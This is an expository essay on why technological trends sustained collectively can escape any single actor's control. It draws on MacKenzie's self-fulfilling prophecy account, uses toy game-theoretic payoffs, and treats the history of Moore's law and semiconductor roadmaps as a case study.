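# Why a Technological Trend Sustained by People Can Still Escape Every Actor's Control

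## Trends that people sustain and no single actor can redirect

A technological trajectory, or trend, is a persistent pattern of technical change in one direction. For example, computers have grown faster for decades, and machines have taken over one manual task after another. Scholars disagree about why such patterns last. Technological determinists argue that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society, while constructivists argue that social processes determine its direction and could have led it elsewhere.

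The sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, split technological determinism into two claims. The first is that technological change causes social change. The historian Lynn White, for example, traced feudalism to the stirrup. He argued that by keeping a horseman in the saddle when he struck, it made mounted combat so effective, and so expensive, that only a society built around an elite of landed warriors could support it. MacKenzie and Wajcman accept that technology matters to how people live together, though they note that the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. They mainly dispute the second claim, that technology changes of its own accord, or simply follows science, and then acts on society from outside.

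Thomas Hughes's history of hydrogenation, the making of chemicals by combining materials with hydrogen at high temperature and pressure, has been cited against the idea that technology follows a natural progression. The German firm I. G. Farben and its predecessors moved from ammonia to wood alcohol and then to gasoline made from coal. The American company Du Pont also took up ammonia and wood alcohol but did not go on to gasoline. The German state wanted independence from foreign raw materials in wartime, while Du Pont worked in a very different environment. Two firms are too small a sample to prove constructivism, but they do show that the next step depended on which firm was taking it.

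### A prophecy and an institution

Economists such as Richard Nelson, Sidney Winter and Giovanni Dosi have described sequences like Farben's as technological trajectories, sometimes calling them "natural". Donald MacKenzie objected to the adjective in "Economic and Sociological Explanations of Technological Change" (first published in 1992 and included in *Knowing Machines*, 1996). "Natural" can mean what people do without much thought, as when a chemist looks for a new drug similar to yesterday's. It can also mean determined by nature, and the word "trajectory" suggests this second meaning, since a stone's path is set by physics once someone has chosen a direction and thrown it. MacKenzie grants that a lasting pattern of technical change has momentum, but "never momentum of its own".

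He replaces the comparison to a stone with an explanation based on expectations. He calls a trajectory a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning a prediction that comes true partly because people act on it. Inventors work where they expect progress, investors put their money there, and users adopt what they expect to succeed. If the effort succeeds, the result confirms their original belief. In his main example, supercomputer designers set their speed targets by a shared estimate of how fast such machines would improve. He writes that sociologists can make essentially the same point by calling a trajectory an institution, which means a pattern of conduct that lasts because people have interests in it and expect it to last.

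Much of this conduct is habit. MacKenzie draws on economists in the tradition of Herbert Simon, who doubted that firms can maximize profit, because they lack the information to find the best option. Firms instead follow rules of thumb, which they review only when results turn bad. In a survey published in 1968, one engineer said he would mechanize even if labour were slightly cheaper than a machine. If enough engineers do the same, mechanization continues even though nobody has decided that it should.

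The prophecy can also change the technology itself. Drawing on the economists Brian Arthur and Paul David, MacKenzie argues that technologies tend to improve as more people adopt them, because adoption brings experience and research money. A technology that took an early lead only because people expected it to win can therefore become better than its rivals, and a later change in expectations does not undo the improvement.

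### The run on the bank

The American sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and illustrated it with a fictional bank. The bank is sound in 1932, but a false rumour of insolvency leads some depositors to withdraw their savings. Others see the queue, panic and join it. Within two days the bank fails, which makes the rumour true. Merton saw the same pattern when two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each responds to the other's preparations with its own, and their anticipation of war helps to cause it.

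Merton's cases all involve a mistake, and the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes the mistake part of the definition. For Biggs, a belief must cause behaviour that makes the belief true, and at least some of the people involved must wrongly think that their belief merely reflected the facts. British drivers know that they keep left because other British drivers do, and they switch without difficulty in France. Driving on the left therefore does not meet the definition, and Biggs calls it a self-enforcing convention.

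MacKenzie uses "self-fulfilling prophecy" in the wider sense. He follows a fellow sociologist, Barry Barnes, for whom all social institutions, most obviously money, work partly like self-fulfilling prophecies. This usage is reasonable, but it blurs a difference that matters in practice. Some engineers may think they are following nature when they are following each other. Like Merton's depositors, they are mistaken, and somebody could correct them. Other engineers already know they are following each other, and telling them so would not change what they do, just as telling a driver that keeping left is "only a social convention" would not make her switch sides.

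Even joining a bank run is less of a mistake than it looks. Biggs points out that a depositor who withdraws from a sound bank loses little, while one who stays with a failing bank loses everything, so withdrawing is rational even for somebody unsure of the rumour. Understanding how a run works gives a depositor a better reason to join it. A depositor who has read Merton may know for certain that the bank was solvent this morning, but she also knows that no bank holds enough cash to repay everyone at once, and she can see the queue.

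### From "all of them" to "one of them"

Constructivism makes a certain inference very tempting. People sustain the trend; what people sustain they can stop sustaining; therefore people can change the trend.

The argument that people sustain a trend and can therefore redirect it tends to use "people" in two senses. In the premise, the word refers to everyone involved, taken together. In the conclusion, it tends to mean a particular actor, such as a company or a minister, whom one can then blame for not acting. If a trend rests on the conduct of many actors, that supports the claim that they could redirect it by acting together. It does not follow that any one of them could redirect it alone.

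Suppose a bank has 1,000 depositors with equal savings and enough cash to repay 200 of them. The bank survives if they all stay at home, but if 999 queue to withdraw their savings, the one who stays at home can't save it. Any group of 800 or more can save the bank by staying away, and no smaller group can do so by itself. Depositors do sustain the bank, but knowing this isn't enough to work out how many must stay away to save it, or how that many frightened people could find each other and agree before the doors open.

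MacKenzie comes close to saying this in a passage about something else, where he remarks that one firm may be able to alter its environment only slightly, while the behaviour of all the firms together largely constitutes that environment. MacKenzie and Wajcman give the historical example of personal computing. Hobbyists, the radical counterculture and earlier work on shared mainframes all helped to shape it, but they write that "no one actor determined the shape it was to take". Money and authority do not always give an actor control. The American military paid for much of the early development of electronics and wanted smaller components. It got them through the integrated circuit, which was not the approach it had originally preferred.

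A single actor is not always helpless. MacKenzie adds in the same passage that some firms plainly alter their environment more than slightly, and a depositor who held 85 per cent of the savings in the example above could rescue the bank alone. Meyer and Schubert, who study how paths of innovation form, treat processes beyond the actors' control and deliberate action by powerful actors as two ends of a continuum. Determining where a given trend sits on that continuum requires evidence about that trend, not just the general fact that trends are social.

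The opposite error, which is at least as common, is to conclude that nobody can stop the trend because no single actor can. This leads back to determinism by inferring, in the notation above, that Can fails for every group because it fails for every individual. The bank with 1,000 depositors also refutes this inference.

### Conduct, pace and direction

"Control", like "people", is ambiguous. It can refer to three separate powers: control of one's own conduct, control of the whole field's pace, and control of the field's direction.

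A factory owner who refuses to buy a machine controls her own conduct. If her competitors buy it anyway, her refusal has almost no effect on the pace of mechanization in her industry, and none on the kind of machine that engineers design next. Anyone who cites her refusal as evidence that factory owners control mechanization has confused control over one's own conduct with control over the trend.

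A trend's direction can also vary independently of its pace. According to David Noble's history, which MacKenzie discusses at length, American manufacturers had two ways to automate machine tools. "Record-playback" left skilled machinists in control of speeds, cuts and output, while "numerical control" gave those decisions to management. It is far from clear that numerical control was the only workable method, and Noble argues that it won because managers wanted power over the shop floor. If he is right, the industry might have automated just as fast in another direction.

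American managers, as a group, may have controlled the direction of their technology for a time. But MacKenzie argues that a firm or industry that pursues control over its workers at the expense of profit will shrink or die unless something protects it from competition, a point he thinks Noble underrates. Military funding arguably protected the American machine-tool makers, but much of the sector later lost out to Japanese manufacturers, who cared less about controlling their workers. So even a whole national industry, acting more or less in concert, could direct its technology only while it was sheltered from foreign manufacturers, whose choices also mattered.

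Competition can also weaken actors' control over their own conduct. MacKenzie and Wajcman write that technical change "is forced on" enterprises in a competitive market, because they cannot survive if they stand still forever. They say much the same of states that face war, which can expect defeat if they fall behind. A factory owner can still refuse a new machine, but may lose the factory as a result.

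### The difficulty in MacKenzie's own examples

MacKenzie argued that technological trajectories are not natural, and his examples also show how people can sustain a trend they do not want. He observes that mechanization has often seemed undesirable to workers who feared for their jobs or skills, and sometimes to managers who disliked change, investment and uncertainty. These managers mechanized anyway because they assumed that other firms and countries would, and that a firm that did not would go out of business.

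Suppose one of these managers reads MacKenzie's chapter and agrees with all of it. She now thinks mechanization happens because managers like her expect each other to mechanize, not because it follows from the nature of machines. But her forecast of what her rivals will do next year hasn't changed, so she has the same reason to buy the machine as before. When she buys it, she gives her rivals more evidence for their forecast that she will mechanize.

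MacKenzie's other example is the increasing accuracy of nuclear missiles. Some people thought this undesirable because it might make a first strike attractive, but they often failed to oppose it because they assumed that nothing could stop it. MacKenzie counts their silence among the factors that made the increase possible. According to *Reviews* (1994), a set of book reviews from the American Physical Society, even the US Navy actively opposed greater accuracy in its submarine missiles, yet it ended up with better guidance systems because longer ranges required them.

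MacKenzie presents the managers and the silent opponents as similar cases, but they differ in an important way. A manager expects to suffer if she holds back alone, whereas the opponents, as he describes them, expected only that protesting would be useless.

### Does talk of inevitability feed itself?

MacKenzie and Wajcman would probably dislike how the argument has just used their work. They attack determinism because it "promotes a passive attitude to technological change". People who believe that technology simply changes will ask how to adapt to it rather than how to shape it, which removes a large part of how they live from politics. Showing that a trend is social is supposed to counter this passivity. Dotson (2015) has a related worry about democracy, and examines how citizens come to believe that certain technologies are obligatory or unavoidable. Given these concerns, the claim that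 a trend escapes every actor's control looks like determinism restated in sociological terms. It might even be harmful, because people who hear that nobody can stop a trend will not try to stop it, and their inaction helps it continue.

The objection is a good one, and the missile case supports it, but how widely it applies depends on which belief drives people's actions. Biggs's test is to ask whether the outcome would change if only the belief changed. If the opponents of missile accuracy had thought protest might succeed, some of them would have spoken up, because their doubt was what held them back. That might not have been enough to change the outcome, since MacKenzie calls their silence only one factor. The manager, however, would buy the machine even if she stopped believing mechanization was inevitable, as long as she still expected her rivals to mechanize. She acts on a belief about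 other firms, and that belief may well be correct.

Real cases will usually mix the two. A manager who keeps hearing that mechanization is inevitable will naturally infer that her rivals have heard it too and will act on it, so loose talk about inevitability can make her more certain of what they will do. It may be true that no firm can stop the trend alone, which is a reason for firms to act together. But it does not follow that nobody can stop it, and saying so discourages the joint action that might have worked.

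Merton argued that the circle breaks when people abandon the belief that started it, but he had little faith in telling them the truth. Questioning a deep-rooted belief is "no simple act of the will", he argued, and education works slowly at best, so he looked to institutions instead. An average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations during the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the four years around the crash of 1929. In the twelve years after the federal government introduced deposit insurance and other banking laws, the average fell to 28 a year.

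Those figures somewhat overstate the support for the theory. Biggs reviews later research by economic historians and finds little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. The banks that failed in the 1930s, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932, differed from the survivors beforehand. State deposit insurance in the 1920s seems to have halved the suspensions caused by runs, but these were only a small share of all suspensions. Much of the fall to 28 a year must therefore have had other causes.

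The mechanism still holds after the correction. Deposit insurance changed what each depositor stood to lose by staying at home, so the length of the queue no longer mattered. Depositors did not have to be brave, trust one another or understand Merton's argument. But insurance did require a government with authority over all the banks concerned, which depositors could not have set up among themselves during a run.

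MacKenzie does not claim that believing in a trend is enough to produce it. Many technological prophecies fail, and one of his examples is the widespread expectation in the 1960s that airliners would keep getting faster, as they had in previous decades. Which patterns can become institutions depends partly on the material world, and he sympathises with the economists' instinct that technology "cannot be shaped at will, whether by markets or by societies". A trend may therefore stop although everyone expects it to continue and nobody has chosen to leave it. Even Can({1, 2, …, n}), the most that constructivism seemed to offer, is not guaranteed, because all the actors together might agree on a new direction and find that the machines do not work.

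## Why leaving is costly

A firm that wants to leave a trend may stay because it expects other firms to stay, because its rivals would gain at its expense, or because it has already paid for equipment it can't use for anything else. MacKenzie's reluctant managers could have had any of these reasons. An outsider would have trouble telling which, since the firm keeps buying machines in every case. The reason matters to anyone trying to help firms leave, because a promise that overcomes one of these obstacles may do nothing about the others.

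Five identical firms are enough to show this. The payoffs below are imaginary and can stand for millions of dollars a year.

### Expectations

Suppose five firms can each follow the trend or choose an alternative technology. A firm earns 2 for every other firm that makes the same choice, and following the trend has a fixed cost of 3. Shared suppliers and a common pool of trained staff would produce payoffs of this kind. Each firm earns 2 × 4 − 3 = 5 if all five follow the trend, and 2 × 4 = 8 if all five choose the alternative. But a firm that switches to the alternative while the other four stay with the trend earns 0.

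| Other firms that stay | Payoff from following | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 6 |
| 0 | −3 | 8 |

Economists call this a coordination game. Each firm does best by doing what the others do, so more than one outcome is stable. When everyone follows the trend, a firm that leaves alone has its payoff drop from 5 to 0. When everyone has left, a firm that goes back alone has its payoff drop from 8 to −3. No firm moves in either case, although all five would prefer that everyone left.

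If *k* of the four other firms stay, following pays 2*k* − 3 and leaving pays 2(4 − *k*), so leaving is better when *k* is below 2.75, which means when at most two others stay. A firm doesn't need to be sure that its rivals will leave, or even to think that any particular one probably will. If it gives each of the four the same chance of staying, it should leave once that chance falls below about 69 per cent.

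Credible assurance is enough to get these firms to leave. If they agree on a date and each believes the others will keep to it, keeping to it is in each firm's own interest. They have good reason to believe one another, because a firm that secretly meant to stay would lose 2 for every rival it talked into leaving. The agreement doesn't have to include all five firms. Four that leave together earn 6 each, up from 5, even if the fifth never leaves. Three that leave together earn only 4 each at first, less than before, but the other two would then do better by joining them.

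Payoffs like these also make a trend look stable until shortly before it collapses. If one firm leaves, each of the other four still earns 3 by following and would earn 2 by leaving too, so they stay. If a second firm leaves, each of the remaining three earns 1 by following and could earn 4 by leaving. All three will leave unless one of the first two goes back before they do, which would raise its payoff from 2 to 3. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes something similar in information technology and biotechnology, where expectations grew for a while and then more or less suddenly stopped coordinating anyone.

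### Competition

Now suppose a firm earns 6 by continuing with the trend, but each firm that continues costs every firm 3, itself included. A price war works roughly this way, because each firm's extra output lowers the price for all of them. If all five firms continue, each ends up with 6 − 15 = −9, whereas each gets 0 if they all stop.

| Other firms that continue | Payoff from continuing | Payoff from stopping |
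|---|---|---|
| 4 | −9 | −12 |
| 3 | −6 | −9 |
| 2 | −3 | −6 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 |

In every row, a firm does better by 3 if it continues, because it collects the whole 6 and bears only 3 of the damage. The other four firms together bear 12. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each actor gains by continuing whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all stopped.

Assurance that the others will stop is not enough to make a firm stop here. If four firms sincerely promise to stop and the fifth believes them, the fifth can earn 0 by stopping or 3 by continuing, so it continues. The promises are also harder to believe. Each rival that stops saves a continuing firm 3, so a firm that intends to continue has a strong reason to promise that it will stop.

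A penalty works if it is above 3 and somebody can detect a breach. With a penalty of 4, a firm that continues alone gets 3 − 4 = −1, so stopping is better. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed 6, and if they catch a quarter, it must exceed 12. All five firms should want such a penalty, even though it would apply to them, because it takes each from −9 to 0 and no firm ever incurs it.

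Real firms meet the same rivals year after year and can punish a cheat themselves, which can be enough to deter cheating. Suppose the firms agree to stop, and that after any breach they all go back to continuing for good. A cheat gains 3 once and then loses 9 in every later year, so cheating is worth it only to a firm that values each year at less than a quarter of the one before. But this punishment depends on detection as much as a fine does. It also fails to deter cheating if a year's lead is enough to win the whole market, because the others then have no later year in which to punish the winner.

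Incomplete agreements are more awkward here than in the coordination game. If three firms bind themselves to stop and two continue, the three get −6 each, which is better than −9, but the two outsiders get 6 − 6 = 0, which is better still. So every firm has reason to want the others to agree to stop while it continues.

### Sunk investment

The last example needs only one firm. Suppose, for simplicity, that a plant for either the established technology or the alternative costs 100 and lasts indefinitely. At 10 per cent interest, either plant costs its owner 10 a year, whether the owner borrows the money or gives up interest on it. The established plant earns 8 a year, and the alternative earns 12.

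Before the firm builds anything, the alternative is the better choice, since it would earn 12 − 10 = 2 a year and the established technology would earn 8 − 10 = −2. No firm that knew these figures would choose the established technology, but the firm might have expected to earn more than 8, or the alternative might not have existed yet. Once the firm has built the old plant, it must pay 10 a year for it whatever it does next, so that cost no longer affects the choice. Running the old plant brings in 8 a year, while building the new one would bring in 12 minus the 10 a year it costs to finance, or 2, so the firm keeps the old plant.

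The firm stays because the alternative requires another 100 and the old plant doesn't. It ignores what it has already spent, as textbooks say it should, so this differs from the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue a bad project because they have already spent so much on it.

Assurances about the other firms won't change the firm's decision, because it would keep the old plant even if it had no rivals. Compensation of more than 6 a year could persuade it to give up the plant, as could a single payment of more than 60, which yields the same at 10 per cent. Paying five firms this way would cost more than 300. Being able to sell the old plant for more than 60 would also be enough to move the firm, so the plant's low resale value keeps it from leaving.

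A government can spend much less by acting at the right time. If it acts before firms build, it has nothing to compensate. The same is true if it waits until the old plants wear out, because a firm that has to spend 100 on a new plant anyway will choose the better one. *Time strategies in environmental innovation policy*, a 2007 working paper from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, likewise examines when policy can most effectively overcome a lock-in. Its example is the fuel cell in cars, which has to displace an established engine and needs a network to supply hydrogen.

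If all the firms left, they would all be better off in the expectations and competition examples, but in the sunk investment example each would be worse off by 6 a year, because spending an extra 100 would raise its earnings by only 4. Paying these firms to switch makes sense only if each old plant does more than 6 a year of harm to other people, for example through pollution.

Large enough penalties could change what firms do in all three examples. A tax of more than 6 a year on the old plant would make its owner switch as surely as compensation would, but the owner would bear the loss and would probably fight the tax. A fine for following the trend would work in the coordination game, but a believable announcement would also work and would cost almost nothing.

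### How a trend becomes harder to leave

The examples so far each show a single moment, so they don't explain how five sensible firms came to follow a trend that pays 5 when they could have had 8.

The usual explanation is path dependence, which means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the merits of the options. Arthur and David, whose work MacKenzie drew on, made the idea familiar in the study of technology. David's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned it because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout.

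The coordination game above is also path dependent, because the same five firms with the same payoffs can settle on either technology, depending on when the alternative becomes available. Suppose both technologies are available from the start, and the firms choose one at a time, each looking only at what earlier firms have done. The first firm compares 0 with −3 and picks the alternative. The second compares 2 with −3 and does the same, and eventually all five earn 8. Now suppose the alternative is invented a few years later, when all five firms already follow the trend. No firm will switch alone, so each keeps earning 5.

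In real industries the payoffs also change as a technology spreads. Joly, in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, lists the four sources of increasing returns that Arthur identified in 1989. Other products come to fit the technology, production gets cheaper with scale, users learn how to get more out of it, and each user benefits when others use it too. The example includes only the last of these.

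Suppose experience makes the trend worth 1 more each year to every firm that follows it, and that this experience is useless for the alternative. After four years, each firm gets 9 if all follow the trend and still only 8 if all leave, so the alternative is no longer better. A firm will now leave only if it expects at most one other firm to stay, whereas before it would have left even if it expected two to stay. Joly calls options that nobody develops early "dead options". His example is agricultural research, where genetically modified crops have shut out ecological farming methods that might have brought wide social and environmental benefits.

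Joly concedes that nobody can be sure whether an industry took the most efficient path. In the example, we assume the alternative is worth 8 to each firm if all five leave, but a real firm has to estimate that value for a technology hardly anyone has used. If the firms think the alternative has an even chance of working and is worth nothing if it fails, leaving together is worth 4 to each of them on average. Staying is worth 5, so they will stay, however much they trust one another. They need evidence about the technology as well as assurance about their rivals, and it's hard to see who will produce that evidence while everyone works on something else.

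### From promise to requirement

Path dependence explains why firms stay with a technology they have already adopted. Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of innovation, looked at an earlier stage, when there is little more than a claim about what a technology will do. In his doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), he argued that people turn promises into requirements. His cases were a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the field of membrane technology (filtering liquids and gases through thin barriers), and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television.

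In rough outline, the cycle begins when someone offers a vague picture of what a new technology could make possible. Others take it seriously enough to ask what the technology would have to do, and their answers become specifications. The specifications justify a budget and a project, which Borup and Konrad describe as a protected space for the work. Results from the project support a more definite promise, and the cycle repeats. The gap between the promise and the actual work may shrink with each round, though Borup and Konrad note that it doesn't always.

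Researchers and firms also watch what others in their field are doing. In membrane technology, they wanted to know what Shell was planning, what the Japanese research programmes contained and how far the companies in California had got. They treated activity elsewhere as proof that the field was real, and then added to it. One person van Lente interviewed even counted van Lente's own research as evidence, reasoning that if somebody from a university was writing the history of membrane technology, it must be something to take into account.

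Joly describes the sequence as running from several options to a promise, then to requirements and necessity. He adds that promoters usually warn that there is no time to lose, because latecomers will find no place left. In the coordination game, a promise changes how many rivals a firm expects to follow. A firm that expects only one other to follow will choose the alternative, for a payoff of 6 rather than −1. If it then reads about three national research programmes and comes to expect three followers, it will follow too, for a payoff of 3 rather than 2. The firm could be right to expect those rivals to follow even if the promise is quite wrong about the technology.

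These are case studies of fields where people did respond to a promise. A promise that everybody ignored would have left sociologists little activity to study, so the cases can show how the process works but not how often it happens.

### Waiting games

People can also generally accept that a technology is promising and that innovation is necessary, yet hardly anyone acts. Researchers call this impasse a waiting game. *Waiting Games* (Robinson, Le Masson and Weil, 2012) describes it as arising "over and above the strategies of individual actors".

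Parandian, Rip and te Kulve (2012), in *Dual dynamics of promises, and waiting games around emerging nanotechnologies*, found waiting games in two fields: organic and large-area electronics, and the use of nanotechnology to deliver drugs in the body. In both, the promise was open-ended, which made it powerful in policy debates because a technology that might do almost anything is easy to support. But firms were reluctant to invest in particular products because nobody had spelled out what customers would want.

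The coordination game reproduces this if the alternative technology is replaced with the option to wait. A firm that starts work on the new technology earns 2 for each other firm that does the same, minus 3, while a firm that waits earns 0. If all five firms start, each earns 5, but a firm that starts alone loses 3. A firm should therefore start only if it expects at least two others to join it. The same expectations about other firms that hold a firm in an established trend can keep a new trend from beginning.

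An open-ended promise makes matters worse, because the 2 comes only from firms working on the same thing. Suppose all five firms are convinced, but each picks a different application. Each then works alone and loses 3. More enthusiasm for the technology in general wouldn't help them. They need somebody to narrow the promise to a product, or to settle the rules for selling it. *Emerging Technologies and Waiting Games* (te Kulve, 2010) follows attempts to settle such rules in food packaging, where firms hesitated to take up nanotechnology despite its expected benefits. Successive waves of initiatives left a growing patchwork of rules and practices.

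Waiting games are a problem for van Lente's account if it means that promises always harden into requirements. They fit it well enough if the hardening depends on turning a vague picture into a specification, which these fields had trouble doing. Whether the delay is bad is a separate question, and groups that have called for a moratorium on nanoparticles until someone establishes their safety would presumably welcome it.

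### Telling the mechanisms apart

*Time strategies in environmental innovation policy* sensibly points out that knowing exactly what resists a change may help in choosing measures to overcome it. For the three mechanisms here, the most useful question is what a firm would do if it were certain that all the others had left. A firm held only by its expectations would leave too. A firm held by competition would stay and enjoy the extra profit. A firm with a sunk investment would also stay, but it would have done so whatever the others did.

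| | Expectations | Competition | Sunk investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all the others had left, would a firm leave too? | Yes (8 against −3) | No (0 against 3) | No (2 against 8) |
| Would a newcomer without a plant join the trend? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would the firms want a rule that made them all leave? | Yes (8 against 5) | Yes (0 against −9) | No (2 against 8) |
| What happens to the others' reasons for staying when one firm leaves? | They weaken | They stay the same | They stay the same |

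Newcomers' choices are especially useful evidence of why established firms stick to a technology. Sunk investment is the likely reason if every new entrant chooses something else, but probably not if the entrants choose the old technology too.

Asking firms directly is of limited use in finding out which game they are in. "We would stop if the others did" is true of a firm in a coordination game, but a firm in a prisoner's dilemma has every reason to say it too, because it loses nothing by saying it and might persuade a rival to stop. The talk of urgency that Joly describes doesn't distinguish the two games either. A manager who says that her firm must not fall behind may be afraid of ending up with a technology that nobody else supports, or of losing customers to a cheaper rival. These fears have different remedies, and she may never have had to decide which of them she has.

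What firms do is better evidence, but the revealing moments are rare. Examples are how the remaining firms respond after two or three rivals drop out, and what a firm builds when its old plant wears out. Even then, other things will have changed at the same time. If a recession drives out two firms and the other three follow, those three may have been reacting to their rivals' departure or just to the recession.

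Most real firms will also face more than one obstacle. Suppose a firm gains 3 a year by continuing because of competition and another 6 because its plant is already there. Leaving then costs it 9, so a certain penalty of 4 for continuing won't make it leave, though it would have if competition were the only obstacle. Or suppose the alternative in the coordination game now requires each of the five firms to build a new plant at 10 a year while its existing plant still runs. If all five left, each would get 8 − 10 = −2, against 5 for staying. If they had promised each other to leave without working this out, they would all break the promise, and an observer would think they had been cheating in a prisoner's dilemma. A later date for leaving might have been enough, but the obvious response would be to penalize broken promises.

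## Moore's law as a forecast and a production target

Those examples used imaginary payoffs. The computer industry provides better evidence because computer makers openly discussed the rate of progress they expected, and a designer could turn that rate into a specification with simple arithmetic.

Supercomputer designers from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s worked from a shared estimate of progress, which might be, for example, a factor of 10 every five years (58 per cent a year, or a doubling about every 18 months). They used it to judge what their competitors would be selling by the time their own next machine was ready. The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer told MacKenzie that he had decided his machine must be 10 times as fast as its predecessor, the Cyber 205. He then asked a microchip expert how much faster chips were likely to become, and was told about 4 times. He had to find the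 remaining factor of 2.5 (10 ÷ 4) by making several processors work at once.

The designer took the target speed as given and changed the machine to meet it, rather than working out what speed the available chips and processors would allow. If the expert had expected chips to become only twice as fast, the designer would have needed a factor of 5 from extra processors. Bad news about components therefore changed the design but not the target, at least while the extra processors looked feasible. Each machine that reached roughly the expected speed gave the next designer more reason to rely on the same estimate.

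The estimate also discouraged designers from aiming much higher than tenfold. Supercomputer customers were rich, but few machines cost more than $20 million, and everyone agreed that a higher speed goal meant a higher price and a greater chance of failure. A designer who proposed a hundredfold gain would have had to persuade managers and financiers, who could point to the usual rate as the realistic one. Fear of falling behind explains only why nobody aimed much lower than tenfold, so this upper limit is also needed to explain why the trend was so steady.

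MacKenzie's direct evidence is one designer's account. He had not yet interviewed Seymour Cray, the most famous designer in the field, or the designers of the Japanese machines, but he thought the evidence pointed to similar reasoning in most of the industry. Microchips are a much larger case. For decades, people have revised and misquoted Moore's forecast and used it as a target.

### Moore's forecast and its revisions

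In 1965 Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published an article about the economics of putting many components on one chip. A simple chip cost about the same to make however many components it held, so adding components lowered the cost of each. But it also raised the chance that a defect would ruin the whole chip. At any given time, the cost per component was therefore lowest at a particular number of components per chip, and that number rose as manufacturing improved.

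Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), traces what happened to Moore's argument. Moore estimated that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component was about 10 in 1962 and about 50 in 1965. He observed that this number had been doubling every year and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He thought this would require only engineering effort, not fundamental research.

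In 1975 Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, revisited his forecast. Chips had become about 20 times larger since 1959 and their components about 32 times denser, which together explained a 640-fold increase in the number of components. The forecast required an increase of about 64,000-fold, which left a factor of 100 unexplained. Moore attributed it to clever circuit design, which he thought could contribute little more, and he predicted that by the end of the decade the count would double only every two years. Tuomi objects that no chip with 64,000 components existed. The newest chip in Moore's chart stored 16,384 bits, and Intel soon stopped making it. Moore had also switched from counting the components on the cheapest chips to counting those on the most complex ones.

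Moore's chart also showed no chips from 1965 to 1968 because, he later explained, hardly any product in those years came close to what was technically possible. Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the chart for a wider public in 1977 without that explanation, and readers saw nearly two decades of unbroken doubling. The most popular version of the law, a doubling every 18 months, was not Moore's. He complained that he had said "one year, and then two years."

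Moore doubted that anybody was planning a business around his forecast in 1975. Decades later he described it as "something that almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", a remark reprinted in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. By his account, the forecast became a target after its first ten years, which are the years usually cited to prove how accurate it was.

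### A common date for suppliers

Suppose a chip maker's next factory needs a new machine for printing circuits, a new light-sensitive chemical and a new measuring instrument. Three suppliers each spend several years developing one of them. If the machine and the chemical are ready in 2000 but the instrument takes until 2002, the factory opens in 2002, and two of the suppliers have spent their money two years too early. A supplier gains nothing by finishing in 1998. Each does best by being ready when the others are, as in the coordination game, except that here the firms are choosing a date.

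The three suppliers could work to many different schedules. A new generation of chips every three years would suit them as well as one every two years, provided they all expected it. They need some reason to settle on the same schedule, and a well-known forecast gives them one. The forecast doesn't have to be particularly well founded, as long as everybody has heard of it and expects the others to use it.

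In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains why chip making came to need help with coordination. Changing one step of the process affects the steps before and after it, and the firms that supply them. Meanwhile, chip makers had been giving up their own long-range research. Moore led the way at Fairchild and Intel, which both kept their researchers close to the factory floor and left basic research to companies such as IBM and RCA. Much of the long-range work moved to equipment makers, universities, research consortia and governments, which depended on one another but could not see one another's research. The historian David Brock compares Moore's law to an act of Congress that the industry's leading institutions in effect passed because it helped them coordinate.

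The industry also put the schedule in writing. Its American trade association published national roadmaps in the 1990s, and by the end of the decade it was working with its counterparts in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan on the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. The 2001 edition looked 15 years ahead and gave separate years for a chip's first demonstration, first samples and mass production. For a one-gigabit memory chip, those years were 1997, 1999 and an expected 2003. A supplier that waited to see the samples would have had about four years left to prepare for mass production.

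Tuomi noticed that the same editors defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, yet based their near-term forecasts for microprocessors on a doubling every three years. He rightly takes this as another sign of confusion about the law. But a supplier planning a product would have used the forecast dates and could safely have ignored the 18-month definition.

Mody argues that even the people who seem to be in charge, including chief executives of chip companies and the managers of the roadmap, are largely locked in "because they believe their collaborators and competitors are locked in". Everyone helps maintain the trend but experiences it as imposed on them.

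Collaborators and competitors keep an executive on schedule for different reasons, though. If she wants three years between generations instead of two, her suppliers may well agree, since a later date suits them as long as they all know about it. Her competitors have no such reason to agree, because they could take her customers in the extra year. A new roadmap with later dates would coordinate the suppliers, but competitors could still release their products sooner.

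Memory chips show how strong the second obstacle could be. In the late 1970s, most American manufacturers tried to get ahead by building their 64-kilobit chips with advanced techniques that they could also use for the next generation, but they had trouble with the techniques. Japanese manufacturers upgraded their 16-kilobit designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. Because the cost of a memory chip falls quickly as production rises, the latecomers had high costs but had to match low prices. By the time most of them were selling 64-kilobit chips, the Japanese firms controlled the market. If American firms had been the only producers, the whole generation could have come out late without much harm to any of them.

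A single supplier can slow everyone else down if nobody can replace it. The factory in the example opens only when the last supplier is ready, so a delay by that supplier holds up all the others. Chip makers can normally choose among several suppliers, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Brock's "legislation" would bind such a firm only if it wanted to keep up.

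### Whether the forecast drove the industry

Tuomi rejects most of this. He writes that Moore's law "never was valid" and did not drive the development of microelectronics, and he concludes that the popular story of a self-fulfilling prophecy is wrong.

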